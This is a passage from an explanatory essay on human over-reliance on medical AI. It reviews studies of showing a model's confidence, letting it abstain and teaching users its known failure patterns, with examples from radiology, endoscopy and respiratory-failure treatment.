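Alien failures in medicine, such as the Adelaide model's missed displaced fracture, often lack both properties. The diagram task was much more forgiving because at least one demonstration in ten failed, anyone could see the mistake, and a bad decision cost less than 50 cents. The main analysis also averaged each person's bids across all the new diagrams, so it measured general willingness to use the tool. A person could bid the right amount on average without avoiding the diagrams that the tool drew badly.

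The bids also changed surprisingly little. The tool's success rate in the demonstrations ranged from 90% to 50%, but bids of 27 and 21 cents imply expected success rates of only 54% and 42%. Participants may have doubted their own instructions or disliked gambling. The small change also fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues measured.

### Showing confidence in each answer

If users can't learn the pattern of failures, the system could report how sure it is of each answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) with 72 people who used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75%. Some participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many predictions out of ten it would get right for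 similar people.

Participants who saw the model's confidence followed it more often when that confidence was above 80%, while the others followed it about equally often whether it was sure or not. Seeing the confidence improved the calibration of participants' trust but did not make their final answers more accurate. The researchers attribute this to people and the model having similar error boundaries. People were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so when the model was unsure, rejecting its answer usually meant choosing a worse one. When it was confident, people mostly agreed with it already.

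*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar overlap among doctors looking for disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Wrong AI advice tended to mislead doctors on cases they were less confident about, and the AI's assessment of those cases was often unstable too.

One response is to estimate the person's reliability as well as the machine's. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Who Should I Trust* with 293 people and the same kind of income task. Their program inferred the rules each person seemed to use, let the person correct them, and measured how often the corrected rules gave the right answer on similar past cases. People trusted the AI more appropriately when guidance compared this estimate with the AI's confidence than when they saw the confidence alone, particularly when the AI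 was wrong. The method would be harder to use on a rare subclass, because there would be few similar past cases.

Showing a system's confidence should help most with alien failures, because people are good at those cases, but only if the system is unsure when it is wrong. The software in the opening example could report 97% confidence in every answer. Because it is right 97% of the time, it would pass an overall calibration check, yet its confidence on the subclass would be 47 points too high.

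Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, modelled how people responded to advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings, and found that confidently wrong advice was the most likely to make them change their response. Exaggerating the advice's confidence still improved people's results, presumably because the advice was right about 80% of the time and they were right less often. The researchers warn against doing this in practice. Their "AI" was the average of other people's answers, so it tended to be unsure about questions that people find hard. Exaggerated confidence would be more dangerous in a system that errs on questions people find easy. Sánchez is also concerned that language models may sound surer than they are because they write fluently, but found no study testing whether this worsens automation bias.

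### Letting the system abstain

A system can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the doctor. Most studies of this idea are simulations that combine answers people and models gave separately. The earlier result in which physicians took over the uncertain chest x-rays came from one such simulation. These simulations assume that a doctor who learns that the AI has abstained will decide as she would have without any AI.

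*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The clinicians worked alone on the first three patients. For the remaining six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

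| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstaining prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. In either case, the abstentions shifted clinicians' decisions toward missed treatment, which Jabbour and colleagues consider the more harmful error for these patients.

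A real product would probably do worse, because it would have to estimate which predictions were wrong. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong prediction, including any that the model had made confidently. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among those who hadn't. Experience might teach people what an abstention means, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

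### Teaching known failure modes

Unlike confidence scores and abstention, teaching users when to trust a system can work even when the system doesn't detect its own error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users "behavior descriptions", which explain how well a system does on particular groups of cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether teaching people about a model's failures helps them. In an earlier experiment, lessons on where a language model tended to fail on exam questions did not make people's final answers more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the experiment had measured the wrong thing, since a person may learn to distrust the model on a question and still not know the answer. They repeated the lessons with 20 people,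 asked them only to predict when the model would fail, and found that 18 improved.

The average doesn't show how sharply accuracy fell in some subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied lessons to questions where those lessons didn't fit, like the radiologist who mistakes ordinary cases for the subclass. The study also had no comparison group, used the same questions before and after, and recruited doctoral students and their friends.

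Stringham and colleagues suggest choosing what to teach by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a pattern, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. The subclass in the opening example has 100 of the 296 errors, so its coverage is 34%, and its error ratio is 1. Both are high enough to make it an obvious lesson. If the subclass were 1 in 1,000 cases instead of 1 in 50, its error ratio would be the same but its coverage would be about 2%. A teacher who ranked lessons by coverage would probably leave it out, however dangerous the errors were, so medical lessons would need to take harm into account.

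A lesson about missed disease also has to use a cue that the radiologist can see before she makes the diagnosis. "Check hips with Paget's disease yourself" is useful because the bone looks abnormal whether or not it is broken, and few hips have the disease. "The software sometimes misses displaced fractures" is much less useful, because she can't tell that a fracture is displaced until she has found it. "Don't rely on the software to rule out a collapsed lung when there is no chest drain" is easy to follow, but most patients have no drain, so she would have to check almost every film herself.

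Practice may help people apply what they are taught. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) studied 60 people working with an AI in a simulated surveillance mission. Beforehand, some read about the AI, some trained alongside it, and some had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the unprepared group. Those who trained with the AI were more willing to experiment but felt they understood its workings less well, and the paper recommends combining reading with training. For radiologists, that could mean reading a short list of known failures, then practicing on real examples mixed with similar cases that the software gets right.

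None of these studies has shown that such training protects patients. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limits early, because they are the most likely to over-rely on it. It also recommends confidence scores, but says it would take a dedicated long-term study to find out how these affect pathologists' training.
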